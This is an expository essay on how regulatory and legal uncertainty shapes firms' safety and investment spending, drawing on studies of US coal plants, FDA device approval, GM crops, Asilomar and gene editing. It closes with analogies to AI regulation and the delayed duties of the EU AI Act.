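Elections are a better test than comment letters because the law fixes their dates regardless of the state of the economy. *Policy Uncertainty and Bank Mortgage Credit* (Kara and Yook, 2019) studies 323 elections for state governor between 1990 and 2014. A new governor can change state taxes and influence who regulates the state's banks. The paper looks mainly at jumbo loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, so a bank that makes one often has to keep it.

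In quarters when a bank's home state held an election, the bank added 13 to 25 percent less in jumbo loans to its books by dollar value, and 4 to 6 percent fewer by number. Banks also cut lending in other states where they did business, which nervous home buyers in the home state can't explain. Kara and Yook also allowed for changes in demand within each state. The cuts were larger when the race was close and smaller for loans in general than for jumbo loans, as one would expect if banks hold back most when the outcome is uncertain and the loan is hard to undo.

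Banks responded similarly to trade policy. *Trade Uncertainty and U.S. Bank Lending* found that banks with more exposure to the trade war of 2018 and 2019 cut lending across their business customers, and that the cuts had real effects on firms that depended on banks.

The findings about elections may not apply directly to an unfinished rule. A bank knows when an election will end, so it can postpone a loan for a few months at little cost. If a rule has no deadline, the bank may decide that waiting is too costly, or it may keep waiting for a decision that never comes, like the firm whose regulator repeatedly postponed it.

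The typical effect on spending on buildings and equipment seems to be smaller. Wright, in *Firm Investment and the Term Structure of Uncertainty*, used share option prices to estimate the gap between investors' uncertainty about a firm over the coming year and over the next 30 days. When that gap was one standard deviation wider, the firm's capital investment in the next quarter was lower by 3.1 percent of its average rate. The figure was 4.4 percent for uncertainty about the economy as a whole. These are correlations, and they cover every kind of uncertainty, not just policy. Spending on research and development, however, rose with uncertainty, which Wright attributes to research giving a firm new options to invest later.

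## How an unsettled rule changes safety spending: US coal plants

Wright's finding that research spending rises with uncertainty, while spending on buildings and equipment falls, suggests that uncertainty changes what firms buy as well as how much they spend. This matters for *safety spending*, the money a firm spends to reduce the harm its products or operations may do to others. A firm can often choose between a lasting measure, which has a large sunk cost and low running costs, and an easily reversed one, which costs little to start but more to continue. If uncertainty about a rule pushes firms towards measures they can reverse, their total spending may hardly change while they put off the investments that would do the most good.

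Coal plants are a good place to look for this effect because US regulators record each plant's emissions and equipment, and two federal air rules were in court for years while plant owners decided what to do.

### Three states contest a sulphur rule

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which harms people's lungs and causes acid rain. Under a programme that began in 1995, US plants need a permit for each ton they emit, and they can trade permits or save them. In May 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule. From 2010, plants in the eastern states it covered would need two permits per ton. Permits dated 2009 or earlier would still cover a full ton, so plants had a reason to cut emissions early and save permits.

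Several states and power companies sued. Some of the lawsuits threatened the whole rule, so every plant owner had some reason to doubt that it would survive. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the covered area, also argued that the EPA should leave them out because they added little to air pollution in other states. This gave plant owners in those three states an extra reason to doubt that the rule would apply to them. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) uses this difference to estimate how legal uncertainty affects spending on pollution control.

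A plant could respond in three ways, of which only the first is a lasting commitment. It could install a scrubber, which is cheap to run but would cost about $160 million for a 500-megawatt plant at the $319 per kilowatt that Dorsey assumes. It could switch to low-sulphur coal, which requires little new equipment but costs more to use, and which plants usually buy on one-year contracts. Or it could buy more permits.

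### When to install a scrubber

In Dorsey's model, a plant pays a known price for its emissions in the first period. In the second, the price is high with probability ρ and low otherwise. The plant can install a scrubber in either period, but it can't get its money back.

Suppose the plant would install one anyway if the price turned out to be high. Installing it now instead of waiting saves the plant an amount *S* in the first period, plus *L* in the second if the price is low. The drawback is that, if the price is low, the plant has spent *K* on a scrubber it could have done without. Ignoring interest, the plant should install now if *S* + (1 − ρ)*L* is more than (1 − ρ)*K*, which means that the scrubber must cost less than

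*K*\* = *S*/(1 − ρ) + *L*.

The saving at the high price doesn't appear in the formula, because a plant that waits will get that saving too. The decision depends on the outcome the firm would regret, as Bernanke argued about investment in general.

Suppose a scrubber saves a plant $20 million in the first period and, in the second, either $10 million if the price is low or $100 million if it is high. With a 75 percent chance of a high price, the plant should install now if the scrubber costs less than $90 million. With a 50 percent chance, the limit falls to $50 million. A plant whose scrubber costs $70 million would install now if the chance were 75 percent but wait if it were 50 percent.

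Dorsey derives four predictions from this. Before the court decides, plants less likely to face the rule should install fewer scrubbers, emit more, and rely more on low-sulphur coal. If the court then upholds the rule, they should catch up.

The model doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because lowering the chance of a strict rule from 75 to 50 percent also makes a scrubber less valuable on average. If the plants in the example had to install now or never, their limit would still fall from $97.5 million to $75 million. That accounts for $22.5 million of the $40 million drop, and the other $17.5 million comes from the greater value of waiting. Dorsey's comparison between states also combines the two effects, so it probably overstates the effect of delaying a rule without making it less likely.

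### What the plants did

Dorsey tracked coal-fired boilers from 2002 to 2011. The emission rates in the table are in pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat.

| Location | Boilers | With a scrubber in 2004 | Emission rate, 2004 | Emission rate, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other states under the rule | 880 | 15% | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| Florida, Minnesota and Texas | 81 | 40% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
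| States outside the rule | 200 | 42% | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Boilers in the three states cut their emissions much less than other boilers under the rule, but they were already newer and cleaner, so they had less to cut. Dorsey dealt with this partly by matching each one to boilers elsewhere with similar age, emissions and access to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. After matching, the difference in cuts was about 0.1 pounds. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that plants facing more doubt reduced pollution by 13 percent less. The 13 percent is presumably a share of their total emissions, since 0.1 pounds is about 14 percent of what boilers in the three states emitted in 2004.

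Other checks mostly support the result. Boilers in the three states had not lagged when an earlier sulphur programme tightened in 2000. Companies with plants both inside and outside the three states also cut less inside them, so the attitudes of local managers don't seem to explain the gap. But the gap shrank to between 0.06 and 0.08 pounds when Dorsey used only nearby plants or only states with similar politics, and in some of these tests it was no longer statistically significant.

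The evidence on scrubbers is clear but comes from few boilers. Among boilers without a scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have one by 2009. Dorsey's sample has only 54 such boilers in those states, so the difference amounts to six or seven scrubbers. Plants in the three states also bought lower-sulphur coal while the case was open and went back to higher-sulphur coal afterwards, as the model predicts. This result is weaker because it loses statistical significance when Dorsey compares each plant only with its own past.

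Doubt about the rule mattered most to plants that bore the cost of new equipment themselves. The gap was 0.24 pounds among plants that sold power at market prices, all of them in Texas, but only about 0.08 pounds among plants whose prices the state regulated. Regulators often let the second group recover the cost of new equipment from customers, so their managers had little reason to wait to find out whether a scrubber was necessary.

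### The ruling and the cost of waiting

In July 2008 a federal appeals court found the whole rule unlawful, but in December it let the rule start on schedule while the EPA wrote a replacement. Florida and Texas remained under the rule, but Minnesota was excused. In 2010, boilers in Florida and Texas that still lacked scrubbers were more likely to get them than similar boilers elsewhere. None of Minnesota's boilers got scrubbers, though only nine there lacked them.

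The timing fits Dorsey's explanation if, as he writes, a scrubber takes 12 to 24 months to install. Zhang (2020), in *Measuring Policy Uncertainty Using Coal Power Plants’ Investment and Exit Decisions*, puts it at around 50 months. If that is right, plants that finished scrubbers in 2010 must have started them well before the ruling, and the catch-up is weak evidence that they had been waiting for the court.

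*Waiting for the Courts* puts the added compliance cost at $124 million. Dorsey had estimated $386 million in January 2017 and $252 million that April, so the figure is sensitive to the method. In the April draft, Dorsey multiplied the extra emissions in Florida and Texas by the price of permits to get $333 million, then subtracted $81 million that Minnesota's plants had saved by not building scrubbers they turned out not to need. Dorsey did not subtract what plants in Florida and Texas gained by paying for scrubbers later.

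In that draft, $252 million equaled a 23 percent increase in compliance costs for plants in Florida and Texas, so $124 million would be about 11 percent. But society lost less than these plants did, because much of the money went to other plants selling permits. The permit system also limited total pollution. Extra tons emitted in Texas used up permits that someone could have used elsewhere or later, so the uncertainty mainly changed where and when people breathed the pollution.

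### A rule that plants could meet by closing

*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022) studies a rule without permits, the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards. The EPA completed the standards in 2012 to limit mercury, arsenic and other poisons from power plants. Generators had until 2015, or 2016 with an extension, to install controls or close. Twenty-one states sued, and in June 2015 the Supreme Court told the EPA to justify the rule further but left it in force.

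Gowrisankaran and colleagues used generators' behavior to estimate how likely they thought the federal mercury rule was to be enforced. They compared generators under state mercury rules, which faced little legal doubt, with generators that faced only the federal rule, and calculated what perceived chance of enforcement would explain the difference in how many closed or installed controls. The estimated chance was about 100 percent in 2012, 74 percent in 2013 and 43 percent in 2014, when the Supreme Court took the case, and it returned to nearly 100 percent in 2015. These estimates are imprecise, and the data for 2014 are consistent with a chance from about 8 to 78 percent.

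They then simulated what would have happened if generators had learned in 2012 whether the rule would apply in 2016, with the chance of enforcement held at its four-year average of 79 percent. Generators' profits over 30 years would have been $1.39 billion higher, almost entirely because they would have spent less on controls and closures. But about four more generators would have stayed open in 2016, and sulphur dioxide emissions would have been 6.6 percent higher. Using the EPA's estimates of harm per pound, Gowrisankaran and colleagues value the harm from the extra pollution at $0.652 billion to $1.776 billion.

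An example in the study shows how settling a rule early can keep some plants open. Suppose controls cost $200 million, the court has an even chance of upholding the rule, and owners must decide before the court rules whether to close their plants. The expected cost of controls is then $100 million, so a plant expected to earn $150 million stays open and one expected to earn $50 million closes. If the court rules first, each plant closes only if the court upholds the rule. An early ruling therefore raises the first plant's chance of closing from zero to 50% and lowers the second's from 100% to 50%.

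Most coal generators at the time were more like the struggling plant, because cheap natural gas had cut their profits. Their owners also thought the rule would probably survive. At a 79 percent chance of enforcement, the expected cost in the example is $158 million, so even the plant earning $150 million would close before the ruling. Of the 183 generators in the study in 2012, 114 were still open in 2016, and 14 had installed controls. Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that settling the matter early would have reduced pollution if closures had been unlikely.

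In the example at 79 percent, all the extra pollution from an early ruling comes from cases in which the court strikes the rule down and plants keep running. Doubt helped because it made some owners act as if a rule were coming when it might not have been. A rule that was certain to take effect would close the same plants without making anyone guess, so the example is not a reason for regulators to keep rules in doubt.

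It is also unclear whether society gained overall. The higher profits from an early decision would outweigh the damage if a pound of sulphur dioxide causes less than about $26 of harm, and the EPA's estimates range from $12 to $34. This comparison leaves out what customers pay for electricity.

The dollar figures may be inaccurate for another reason. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that meeting the federal rule cost $883 million per generator. Zhang's figure of $230 per kilowatt for scrubbers implies about $78 million for a 340-megawatt unit, the average size in that paper's data. Gowrisankaran and colleagues infer the cost from how rarely owners installed controls, so their estimate may include other reasons for not investing in an old coal plant. The finding that an early decision would have kept more plants open seems more reliable, since it depends mainly on how many plants were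 already close to shutting down.

### Spending to keep a rule away

Plants in both cases were waiting for judges, and no single plant could expect to change the ruling by installing a scrubber. But a legislature may decide that it doesn't need a law if an industry already behaves well, which gives firms a reason to spend more on safety while a rule is unsettled.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement and may seek legislation if the polluter refuses. With one firm, some agreement always benefits both sides, and the firm generally cuts more pollution when legislation is more likely. For example, if a law would cost the firm $100 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing, the firm should be willing to spend up to $40 million to avoid it, or up to $80 million if the chance is 80 percent.

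When there are several firms, each may leave the spending to the others. Suppose a law would cost each of five firms $100 million, and a voluntary programme would cost each firm $15 million. If all five joined, the chance of the law would fall by 20 percentage points, and each firm would be $5 million better off on average. But if one firm's participation lowers the chance by only 4 points, joining saves that firm an average of $4 million for the $15 million it spends, so it stays out. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that a smaller group of firms may still have reason to join when the government threatens the whole industry with a tax.

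In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) consider a threat of regulation that comes from citizens rather than a regulator. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so firms can prevent a campaign by cleaning up just enough that it no longer seems worthwhile. In US data on toxic chemicals, they found that firms reduced their releases when the threat of regulation increased. But they measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, and more members might also mean more complaints from neighbours or more customers who care about pollution.

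*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules, especially when every company in the industry joined. The results suggest that firms can head off stricter rules at low cost. Voluntary spending may therefore reduce harm today but leave the public worse off if it replaces a law that would have reduced harm more.

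In an apparent exception to Dorsey's findings, Wang found that firms adopted more pollution controls when climate policy was more uncertain, contrary to the theory of waiting. But polluting firms were also more likely to face EPA penalties and enforcement in those periods, so they may have been responding to a greater threat from the regulator rather than to the uncertainty itself.

### Which effect is stronger

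Much of the disagreement arises because people compare an unsettled rule with different alternatives. A possible rule should usually lead to more safety spending than no prospect of a rule, but less lasting investment than a rule that is certain. In Dorsey's data, plants in the three states cut emissions barely more than plants outside the rule, so the possibility of the rule achieved very little there.

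Waiting should be the stronger effect when a measure is expensive, useful only under one version of the rule, and unlikely to influence the decision. It should also be stronger when a firm can use a temporary measure and expects an answer soon, like the firm in the previous section that delayed its project for a year. Firms that are short of money have a further reason to wait. *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty (2023)* reports that such firms invest less in pollution control than other firms, and that uncertainty about future rules widens the gap.

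The threat of a law should be stronger when a few large firms can act together, lawmakers are watching them, and the law looks likely unless the firms improve. Even then, the threat mainly encourages spending that lawmakers can see. A firm trying to prevent a law has less reason to pay for an effective measure that nobody outside the firm would notice.

Lawmakers can give companies less reason to wait by promising that early investments will count towards whatever rule they eventually adopt. The sulphur rule did this in part by letting plants save permits. But a saved permit is worth more only if the stricter rule takes effect, so the promise was a weaker incentive for plants in Texas than for plants in Ohio.

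### An analogy with AI safety

None of these studies looked at AI developers, so the comparison with AI is only an analogy. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot resembles low-sulphur coal, because a developer can add it quickly, adjust it when the rules change and drop it if no rule arrives. A secure facility that protects a model's weights from thieves is more like a scrubber, and so is a safety research team, because a developer that dismisses its researchers loses much of what they have learned together. If the analogy holds, a long delay in settling an AI rule should lead developers to favour filters over secure facilities and research teams.

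Two differences weaken the analogy. An AI developer benefits from a secure facility even if no law requires one, because the facility also protects its trade secrets. In Dorsey's formula, that benefit raises *L*, the saving if the strict rule never comes, and the developer should be willing to pay one dollar more now for each extra dollar of *L*. The most advanced developers are also few and closely watched, so the threat of a law may affect them more than it affected hundreds of coal plants.

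The two kinds of measure also need different amounts of notice. A developer could comply with a new filtering rule fairly quickly, but it can't build a secure facility or train a research team in a few weeks. A legislature that isn't ready to settle everything could therefore decide early whether to require secure facilities, and leave the details of filtering until it knows more.

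## Slow and unclear approval in biotechnology

A coal plant could keep running while judges decided on the sulphur rule, but US law forbids the sale of a high-risk medical device, such as a heart valve, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A slow decision therefore delays any benefit to patients as well as any harm.

Approval also puts the burden of learning on the first applicant with a new type of product. The regulator has to work out which tests to ask for and how to interpret the results while that applicant waits, and later applicants benefit from the answers without bearing the same burden.

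### The first device of its kind

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, compared review times for high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and silicone breast implants, that the FDA approved between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow groups called product codes. The first device in a code spent 7.2 months, or about 34 percent, longer in review than the first device submitted after its approval.

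By contrast, the FDA reviews the first drug to treat a disease slightly faster than later ones. It has been reviewing drugs for many more years than devices, and it normally expects three phases of trials and a standard set of documents. A device application can use many kinds of trial, and the maker often can't tell in advance which kind the FDA will accept. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device for enlarged hearts, thought in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

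The delay could come from unfamiliar technology or from unclear procedure. To separate them, Stern used cases where the FDA opened a new product code for a technology it already knew. For example, the FDA had been reviewing implantable defibrillators since the 1980s when it put some models with two electrodes into a new code. Among heart devices, the first in a new code waited five to seven months longer, even after Stern controlled for whether the technology was new. New technology made no measurable difference, but only eight devices in this test were the first of their technology, so the estimate of its effect is very imprecise and doesn't rule out an extra wait of almost ten months.

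The evidence on procedure is more direct. The FDA sometimes publishes guidance on what an application should contain and how it will judge the results. It published guidance for drug-coated stents in 2008, six years after the first application and after it had approved four such stents. Stern compared devices in nine product codes that received guidance with similar devices that had no guidance. Guidance was associated with reviews that were 6.1 months, or about 40 percent, shorter.

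Only 15 devices in this comparison came after the guidance, and the drop may overstate the effect of publishing it. The FDA can write guidance only once its reviewers have learned how to judge a device, and by then they might have worked faster anyway. The sample also includes only approved devices, so it may leave out slow applications that were still pending. The 6.1 months can't be subtracted from the pioneer's 7.2, because most devices in the guidance test weren't pioneers. Unclear procedure probably matters more than unfamiliar technology, but exactly how much each contributes to the delay can't be determined from Stern's data.

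*How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* found a similar effect in nanomedicine, which uses very small particles to treat disease. It studied the period around a 2007 FDA report on how to regulate the field and concluded that uncertainty slowed the move from research to practical applications, especially on the newest topics.

### Who goes first

Stern estimates that a 7.2-month delay costs a pioneer at least $6.7 million in financing, or about 7 percent of the $94 million it takes to bring a high-risk device to market. Stern (2013) acknowledged in an online discussion that being first still has advantages. The average pioneer has the market to itself for 3.8 years, so a large company can usually afford the delay.

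Small private companies made up between 7 and 17 percent of the pioneers in heart devices, depending on how Stern defined them, and between 14 and 23 percent of the followers. Their share was smaller among pioneers under all three definitions, as expected, but the difference was weakly significant under two and not significant under the third. Slow review in the EU also uses up patent protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) points out that a device's patent keeps running during the assessment and that device makers, unlike drug makers, can't get an extension to make up for the lost time.

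Industry insiders may already act on the advantage of going second. Stern found that members of FDA advisory committees with recent financial ties to industry were about 18 percent more likely than others to vote for a new device. The difference came from votes for competitors' products, possibly because a rival's approval makes the next application easier. Stern also offers a simpler explanation, that people who are optimistic about new devices are more likely both to work with industry and to vote yes.

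The testing itself can still be useful. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compared the United States with the EU, which required less testing of medical devices, and found that the stricter US rules produced valuable information. In its model, US policy was about right and the EU would have gained from more testing. But *Regulating the Innovators* found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for some devices, innovation increased, particularly among smaller firms, but severe injuries and other serious events did not. For mature technologies, serious events even declined. These findings are compatible if testing is worth most while doctors still know little about a product.

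### Suppliers who feared lawsuits

Unclear liability can keep a product off the market even when the approval process hasn't changed. In 1990 Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Because implants were only a small part of their business, large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market.

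Galasso and Luo (2019) found in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that implant patents then fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, so the fall was in products that had not caused the lawsuits. US firms cut back more than foreign firms, which had better access to suppliers elsewhere. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers didn't measurably change.

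In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later, but didn't rise above its old level to make up for the lost years. Stokey's model predicts a boom of postponed projects once uncertainty ends, so its absence suggests firms abandoned some inventions for good. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, before subtracting any benefit of having fewer faulty implants.

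The implant case combines two effects, because suppliers expected damages to be both higher and less predictable. The case is also unusual. Two earlier studies found that greater liability was associated with more research spending or more patents, perhaps because firms looked for safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that lawsuits led device companies to launch fewer products in the affected categories but didn't reduce their patenting.

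Implants were different because a supplier could stop selling at little cost to itself and leave its customers without a material they needed. Galasso and Luo think AI and robotics could be vulnerable in the same way. For instance, a developer that licenses one general-purpose model to thousands of companies might stop serving hospitals if it feared having to pay for their mistakes.

### How much permanent damage is tolerable

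Economists have applied real options to the approval of genetically modified (GM) crops, using the same reasoning as in Arrow and Fisher's wilderness problem. A farmer who stops planting a GM crop loses the extra profit and can go back to the old seed, so that benefit is reversible. But if the crop's genes have spread to wild plants, they may stay there.

Nobody could put a reliable price on such damage. Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist, and his co-authors therefore calculated how large it could be before approval stopped being worthwhile. They call this limit the maximum tolerable irreversible cost:

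*I*\* = *W*/*H* + *R*.

*W* is the crop's reversible benefits, mostly farm profits, and *R* is its irreversible benefits, such as less lasting harm from pesticides. *H* is the hurdle rate, the number of euros of reversible benefit needed to justify one euro of irreversible cost, after subtracting *R*. In an ordinary cost-benefit test *H* is 1. It is higher when the regulator can wait and benefits are uncertain:

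*H* = β/(β − 1), where β = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √{[(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²}.

Here *r* is the riskless interest rate, σ measures how much the benefits fluctuate each year, and δ is the return that investors require minus the growth rate of the benefits. Suppose *r* is 4.5 percent and δ is 10.5 percent. If benefits fluctuate by 20 percent a year, β is 4.5 and *H* is about 1.3. If they fluctuate by 40 percent, *H* is almost 2, so the regulator should tolerate a much smaller amount of permanent damage.

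*The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)* (Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen, 2007) applied this to Bt maize, which produces its own insecticide. A presentation by Wesseler gives the figures for France: reversible benefits of €62 million a year, irreversible benefits of €0.24 million and a hurdle rate of 1.14. France should therefore have approved the crop if it expected less than about €54 million of permanent damage a year. That limit is equivalent to €467 per maize farm but only €0.90 per person.

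That limit can seem high or low depending on the comparison. It is more than 200 times the crop's estimated benefit from using less pesticide and fuel, so Wesseler and colleagues doubted that the damage could be so large. But they also expected people to be willing to pay more than €1 a year to avoid Bt maize, which suggested waiting. In *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003) found a limit of about €1 per household a year for a herbicide-tolerant beet, and questioned whether people would accept a loss of biodiversity for so little. In *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, they used the same estimates but questioned whether the damage would reach that limit.

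The amount people would pay to avoid GM food is a poor measure of environmental damage. Labels let people who dislike GM maize avoid eating it, but they don't stop genes from GM crops spreading to wild beet.

A deeper problem is that the method derives the hurdle rate from past swings in farm income and treats the permanent damage as known. In the model, a regulator who waits therefore learns about farm profits, but European governments wanted to learn about the damage.

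### What the EU's halt taught and cost

The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004 because several member states refused to consider any until the EU had stricter rules. *Did the Economic Conditions for Bt-maize in the EU Improve* (Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont, 2006) calculates how much damage from Bt maize would be tolerable, using data from 1995 and then from 2004. The limit per household fell slightly between those years, and the case for or against approval hardly changed.

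We can infer little from that result about what scientists learned, because neither calculation included an estimate of the damage. Some evidence did arrive during the halt, from Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations, published in 2003. Researchers planted herbicide-tolerant crops on working farms and counted what lived there. They found fewer weeds and fewer of some insects in the beet and spring oilseed rape than in conventional fields, but more in the maize. In Gans's terms, this was learning by doing on a limited scale, and waiting alone would not have produced the evidence.

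Demont and colleagues estimate that the halt cost €169 million a year in forgone benefits from sugar beet. Wesseler and colleagues write that France lost about €310 million by not growing Bt maize for five years, while Spain gained €135 million by growing it. Those totals are the model's annual figures multiplied by five. The EU had approved Bt maize before the halt began, so France's loss reflects national politics and farmers' own choices as well as EU policy.

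Wesseler and colleagues nevertheless call the postponement "wise", because the EU used the time to write rules for labelling and tracing GM food and for growing GM crops near conventional ones. The rules answered some public concerns, but a clear procedure does little for applicants if the governments that vote on their products remain opposed. Few new crops reached European fields, and two decades after the halt ended, EU farmers still grew only one GM crop, a Bt maize approved before the halt.

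### Golden Rice

Delay matters more when the product might save lives. Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 2 million healthy life years by not introducing the rice between 2002 and 2012, or 1.4 million after discounting. They then asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. Waiting is justified in their model if the feared cost exceeds this share of the rice's net benefits:

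(*r* + (1 − *q*)*k*)/(*r* + *k*).

In this formula, *r* is the discount rate, *k* is the yearly rate at which the truth emerges, and *q* is the chance that the fears prove unfounded. They set *r* at about 3 percent, *k* at 10 percent and *q* at 50 percent, which gives 61 percent. With each life year valued at $500, the rice was worth $2.76 billion, so the government must have feared a cost of at least 61 percent of that, which is $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for ten years.

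The $199 million cost is inferred by assuming that officials weighed costs and benefits as they are weighed in the model, and it depends on a guess about their beliefs. If officials had thought there was a 90 percent chance that the fears were unfounded, waiting would have been more attractive, and a feared cost of about $99 million a year would have been enough to explain the delay.

The estimate of lost life years drew stronger criticism. Opponents objected that the rice wasn't ready in 2002 and that there were other ways to provide vitamin A. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied that regulation had slowed the breeding as well as the approval. Regulators assess each gene insertion separately, which made it too expensive to develop several versions at once. Wesseler and Zilberman also argued that the alternatives had not solved vitamin A deficiency in India and would probably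 cost more.

Their reply shows how approval rules can delay a product long before anyone applies, but it doesn't establish that farmers could have had a useful rice in 2002. The early prototype contained very little beta-carotene, and Indian plant breeders reported in 2017 that one of the improved versions stunted a popular local variety. Each year that the rice wasn't ready lowers the undiscounted total by about 200,000 life years. The delay may still have done great harm, but under these assumptions 2 million is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate. Approval can also be reversed, as in the Philippines, which allowed farmers to grow Golden Rice in 2021 before a court revoked the permit in 2024.

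### Asilomar and rules that loosened

Biotechnology also provides the best-known case of strict early rules that regulators later relaxed. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers had paused some of these experiments the year before because they feared creating new pathogens. The scientists at Asilomar agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet.

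The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited some experiments. The NIH relaxed them substantially at the start of 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only basic precautions.

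By then it had better evidence. Experts at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. A team led by two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested one of the fears directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria inside a maximum-containment laboratory. They found that the altered bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

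The guidelines mostly governed how scientists did experiments and prohibited relatively few of them. Research therefore continued, which allowed this evidence to appear and the NIH to learn from it.

The NIH could also act on what it learned. The guidelines set four levels of containment, so it could move one kind of experiment down a level without changing the rules for the rest. It could amend the guidelines itself, on the advice of a standing committee, because they were conditions of federal funding, not a statute. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The scientists who had to follow the rules wanted them relaxed, and no powerful industry depended on keeping them.

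That last advantage was also a weakness, since many of the experts who judged the evidence stood to gain from looser rules. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientific and commercial interests, as well as evidence, drove the relaxation, and that reassurance about epidemics drew attention away from other concerns. The long record of recombinant DNA work since then suggests that the NIH was right to relax the rules, but a regulator has no such record when it makes the decision.

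### Gene-edited plants in the EU

The EU has found its own early rules much harder to relax. Whether its 2001 directive on GM organisms covers a plant depends on how breeders changed the plant's genes. Many breeders expected lighter rules for gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's existing DNA that could also have arisen naturally. But in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive covered organisms made with such newer techniques.

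The European Commission proposed separate rules for gene-edited plants in July 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The agreement exempts plants with a limited number of edits from most GM requirements if conventional breeding could have produced them, though their seeds must carry a label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide don't qualify. Under the agreement, the law applies two years after it enters into force, so the old rules still governed gene-edited crops throughout 2026.

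ICABR's *Report on the repercussions associated with traceability* (2024) estimates that gene-edited maize would be worth about €4.8 billion a year to the EU and gene-edited wheat about €3.5 billion. Both estimates assume a gain equivalent to 10 percent higher yields, so a year's delay would cost that much only if breeders can achieve such a gain.

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines within three years, whereas the EU will have taken about ten years from the court's ruling. The NIH could change its own guidelines, but the EU needed a new law with the support of Parliament and enough member states. The directive also applies according to the technique used to alter a plant rather than the risk the plant poses, so evidence that a particular edit was harmless might help the plant gain approval but couldn't remove the need to apply.

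### Where the comparison with AI fails

The comparison with biotechnology is direct for some AI products, but not for general-purpose AI. The FDA regulates medical AI as a device. In *The Regulation of Medical AI*, Stern (2022) considers how this affects companies' incentives to innovate.

The FDA judges a stent for a stated use in a defined group of patients. A general-purpose AI model has too many uses to test one by one, its developer may update it every few weeks, and customers connect it to tools the developer has never seen.

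Containment was essential to the success of the recombinant DNA rules. Rowe and Martin could test a frightening possibility because they could keep the bacteria inside the building. After the Hugging Face break-in, AI regulators can't assume that tests of AI agents are as secure. To copy the NIH's approach, they would first need containment that has been tested and works.

A device maker or seed company needs approval before it can sell, while developers can release most AI products without it. When the FDA delays, patients go without a device's benefits, whereas a legislature that delays an AI rule allows harm in the meantime. The Golden Rice estimates are therefore evidence about slow approval, and they don't show whether AI rules should come earlier or later. They would be relevant to AI if governments required a licence before release. The first developer to apply would then face delays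 while the regulator learned how to assess the product, and small developers might prefer to let a larger company go first.

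## How AI rules have been delayed in the EU and the United States

The EU and Colorado each adopted a broad AI law in 2024, and both later postponed their laws' main duties. The EU kept most of those duties, while Colorado removed many of them. In the same period, members of the US Congress repeatedly tried and failed to override state AI laws. These different kinds of delay left companies unsure about different things.

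### The EU's high-risk dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems and cover data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys.

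The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated November 19, would have tied both dates to the arrival of technical standards and guidance. The duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission decided that enough of these were ready, and the duties for products 12 months after. If it made no such decision, they would have started on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

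The original dates remained law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a change. A maker of hiring software therefore had to allow for the possibility that the duties would start in August 2026 if legislators failed to agree in time, in December 2027, or between those dates if the standards arrived early.

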